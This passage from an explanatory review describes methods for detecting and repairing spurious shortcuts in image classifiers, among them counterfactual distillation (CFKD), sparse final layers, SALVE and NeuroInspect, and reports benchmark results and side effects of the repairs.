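3. If the hair is now dark, the classifier changed its answer for a good reason, and the program discards the image. If the edit produced a blond man, add the image to the training data with the label "blond".
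4. Retrain the classifier and repeat the process, because its new counterfactuals may reveal another shortcut.
5. Keep the version whose counterfactuals the teacher accepts most often, rather than the one with the highest validation accuracy.

Bender and colleagues tested this on five datasets. In Square, the classifier has to judge the brightness of a small square, which correlates with the brightness of the background. In one dataset of celebrity faces, smiling correlates with a copyright tag, and in another, blond hair correlates with being a woman. In the tumour dataset, the diagnosis correlates with the hospital that supplied the tissue. In the follicle dataset, which comes from a project with the chemical company BASF, the classifier has to distinguish two stages of egg follicles in rat ovaries by the cells around the egg, but later-stage follicles are usually also larger.

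The table shows the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class (there are two) and presence or absence of the spurious feature. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature scores 50%.

| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Tumour | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Diffusion edits not aimed at the classifier | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
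| DRO (more weight on the worst group) | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| DFR (final layer retrained on balanced groups) | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| P-ClArC (removes the feature from the activations) | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC (penalises sensitivity to the feature) | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five datasets, even though DRO, DFR and both ClArC methods received perfect group labels. These scores come from the datasets' own images rather than from counterfactuals, so the classifier can't have reached them just by learning to match the generator.

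The main weakness is that the teacher in most experiments was another network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data could simply train the classifier on it. The researchers tried a human teacher only on Square, with a weaker correlation. The human's answers improved the classifier, though less than the network's did, while random answers reduced its accuracy to chance. The choice of counterfactual method also matters. With three other methods, the score on the tumour images stayed at 55.3% or fell to around 50%.

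The researchers also knew the spurious feature in every dataset before the repair. The follicle dataset is the most realistic case, because the correlation between size and stage occurs naturally. Of the 1,507 images, 1,235 fit the rule that small follicles are at the early stage and large ones at the later stage, so a classifier using only size would be 82% accurate. The counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before the repair and the cells that define its stage afterwards.

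In their 2026 comparison of repair methods, Delzer and Bender also found CFKD the most consistent when data were scarce and strongly biased. Both helped develop CFKD, so their result does not independently confirm that it works. They found that validation sets contained too few images from the rare groups for developers to choose reliably between repaired models. A developer who lacks photographs of dumbbells without arms will therefore have trouble making the repair and telling whether it worked.

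### A final layer that people can inspect

Editing the network directly requires knowing which units to edit. The final layer of a standard ResNet-50 computes each class score from 2,048 units, far more than anyone can inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one that uses only a few units per class. Their training adds a penalty on the layer's weights β:

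λ((1 − α)‖β‖²/2 + α‖β‖₁)

‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, λ sets the penalty's strength, and α sets the mix. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers ‖β‖²/2 by only 0.005 but ‖β‖₁ by 0.1. The ‖β‖₁ term therefore pushes small weights to exactly zero, which disconnects those units from the class.

On ImageNet, about 20 units per class were enough for an accurate classifier. In one comparison, replacing the original layer with a sparse one lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. When each class kept only its ten largest weights, the sparse layer still reached 69.8%, while the original layer dropped to 58.5%. So a short list of units describes the sparse network fairly well but leaves out much of what the original network uses.

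To test whether people benefit, Wong and colleagues showed online workers visualisations of five units that contributed to a class, with their weights but without the class name. The workers then chose which of three photographs would get the highest probability for that class from the network. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The test measured how well people predict the network's behaviour, and they might still fail to notice that one of the units is spurious.

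Workers in another task described what activated individual units and said whether it was part of the object. The researchers used these descriptions to edit photographs by hand. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

The researchers corrected more than 30% of the sparse network's errors by setting a single unit to zero, but they chose the unit separately for each photograph, knowing the correct answer. They didn't test a network with any unit permanently removed.

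Permanently removing a spurious feature could do harm, because Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features in their study were core features of some other class. For example, one unit responds to flowers, which are spurious for "monarch butterfly" but core for "daisy". Deleting that unit might help the model classify butterflies but make it much worse at classifying daisies. SpuFix, the correction introduced with Spurious ImageNet, avoids this problem by changing only the affected class's score, but it helped most networks very little.

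### Turning a feature down

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, makes permanent but adjustable edits. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features, supplies the candidates. Flovik uses activation maximisation and heat maps to check what a feature represents, then changes each weight w in the classifier's final layer to

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

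c measures how strongly the feature is tied to the unit that the weight belongs to, and α sets the strength of the edit. If w = 2 and c = 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight and an α of 2 removes it. A plus sign in place of the minus strengthens the feature.

On a dataset with ten classes, suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes. The edit was precise, but it made the classifier worse. Another feature responded to towers in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Few people would have guessed from the tower images alone that the feature mattered most for petrol pumps. Side effects were larger on a dataset with 100 classes. Flovik did not use the method to repair a harmful shortcut.

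An earlier system, *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023), did attempt such repairs. It starts from misclassified photographs and calculates the smallest change to the activations that would correct each prediction. It then visualises the units that change most by searching for an image that raises both the unit's response and the class score, while CLIP keeps the image close to the class name. A person picks out the spurious units, and the program retrains the final layer with a penalty on those units' influence.

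On Waterbirds, where the fault was known, Ju and colleagues looked at 30 units and chose six that showed water or forest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.4%, or to 72.4% when they used the accuracy of the worse class to decide which version to keep. Another method, which used extra images, reached 83.6%.

Their result on flowers is more interesting, because nobody had planted the fault. For sweet peas, the class with the lowest accuracy, one of the visualisations showed something like a watermark. Editing three units raised accuracy on sweet peas from 33.3% to 58.3%, while average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 84.3%. Two standard ways of giving difficult classes more weight had no effect on accuracy for sweet peas.

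In this case, a synthetic image led the researchers to an unknown fault and then to better results on real photographs. But they didn't compare sweet peas with and without watermarks or try editing three other units, so the watermark may not be the reason for the improvement.

All of these edits apply to the final layer, but some shortcuts lie in earlier layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) concludes that the choice of layers to repair should depend on the dataset and the type of network. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found that retraining only the final layer of a network already trained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% reached by retraining every layer. For a network trained from scratch on images full of shortcuts, retraining the final layer reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining every layer.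 That network had never learned to represent the object properly, so a new final layer had few useful features to draw on.

### Keeping the model away from some images

Sometimes the simplest response is to leave the model unchanged and limit its use. In Wang and colleagues' study, networks were on average 54.2 percentage points less accurate on photographs of car wheels that prominently showed the rest of the car than on those that didn't. The body of the car is a spurious feature for "car wheel" but a core feature for the car classes, so the networks often predict one of those classes instead. A garage could reasonably use such a network on close-up photographs of wheels, but not on photographs of whole cars unless it cropped them first.

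A restriction requires no retraining, but it has to be enforced, which is easy when the spurious feature is a whole car and much harder when it is a faint tint or an X-ray's exposure. The low accuracy may also partly reflect the labels. In the five classes with the most extreme differences of this kind, 80% of the photographs with the strongest spurious features contained objects from several classes, so a prediction of "car" can be counted as wrong even when the photograph contains a car.

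### When a repair creates another fault

A network can have several shortcuts, and one may compensate for another. Suppose a bird classifier gives 3 points to the bird's shape, 2 to the background and 4 to a watermark. Each feature adds its points to the correct class's score if it fits that class and subtracts them if it misleads, and the classifier is right if the total is positive.

| Photograph | Untreated | Background ignored | Both ignored |
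|---|---|---|---|
| Background fits, watermark misleads | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 |
| Both mislead | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 |

Teaching the network to ignore the background improves the worst case from −3 to −1 but makes it misclassify a photograph it used to get right. Alavi proves that a simplified linear classifier behaves this way, then demonstrates the effect in a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks. Correcting only the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting only its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction, and 98.2% with both.

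Average accuracy can fall even when a repair works. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs with four planted shortcuts. It got 99.2% right on test photographs with the same shortcuts, but a network that used only the animals could get only about 73%. Repairing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. A developer who judged the repaired network by the original test set would probably reject it.

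Bad counterexamples can cancel the benefit. In another experiment, Alavi repaired only the background and let 5% of the edited images show the wrong kind of bird under the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, lower than with no repair. The RoentMod study of chest X-rays had a related problem, where retraining on edited images made the classifier underestimate second illnesses.

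Trying to remove a shortcut can also reverse it. Wong and colleagues examined a text classifier whose developers had retrained it to stop treating mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of abuse. The retrained classifier treated these mentions as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to abusive comments made it accept 62.2% of them.

Alavi's results also distinguish finding a fault from repairing it. The program compared captions of photographs that a network handled badly with captions of those it handled well, and proposed edits based on the differences. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining with edits that changed exactly the right feature and with edits made by an image generator.

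| Dataset | Untreated | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

On these three datasets, the program correctly named the planted shortcuts without any reconstructions. The repair was much weaker with generated edits. The generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. Alavi concludes that the bottleneck is the editor, not the discovery of shortcuts.

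The benchmarks already contained these faults, so finding them was probably easier than it would be in practice. Still, the results suggest that a correct diagnosis does little to improve a model without accurate counterexamples. When DEXTER's words for the background were used only to sort real photographs, retraining worked about as well as with hand-made labels.

A developer who tests the repair with the same generator may not notice that it failed. The X-ray classifier that Xing and colleagues retrained looked much better on generated images but hardly better on real ones. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that its automatic measures can't distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial pattern that also fools other networks. It proposes repairing a large general-purpose model once so that every classifier built on it benefits,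 but those classifiers could also inherit any side effects of the repair.

### From a benchmark to a product

None of these repair studies reports that anyone changed a deployed product because of a reconstruction. The follicle classifier comes closest, since BASF staff took part in the research and Bender and colleagues designed the method for laboratories that have to document how their software makes decisions. Laboratories would use the classifier to compare follicle counts in the offspring of rats exposed to a chemical with counts in untreated animals. The study reports accuracy on individual follicles but not whether the repair made those counts more reliable.
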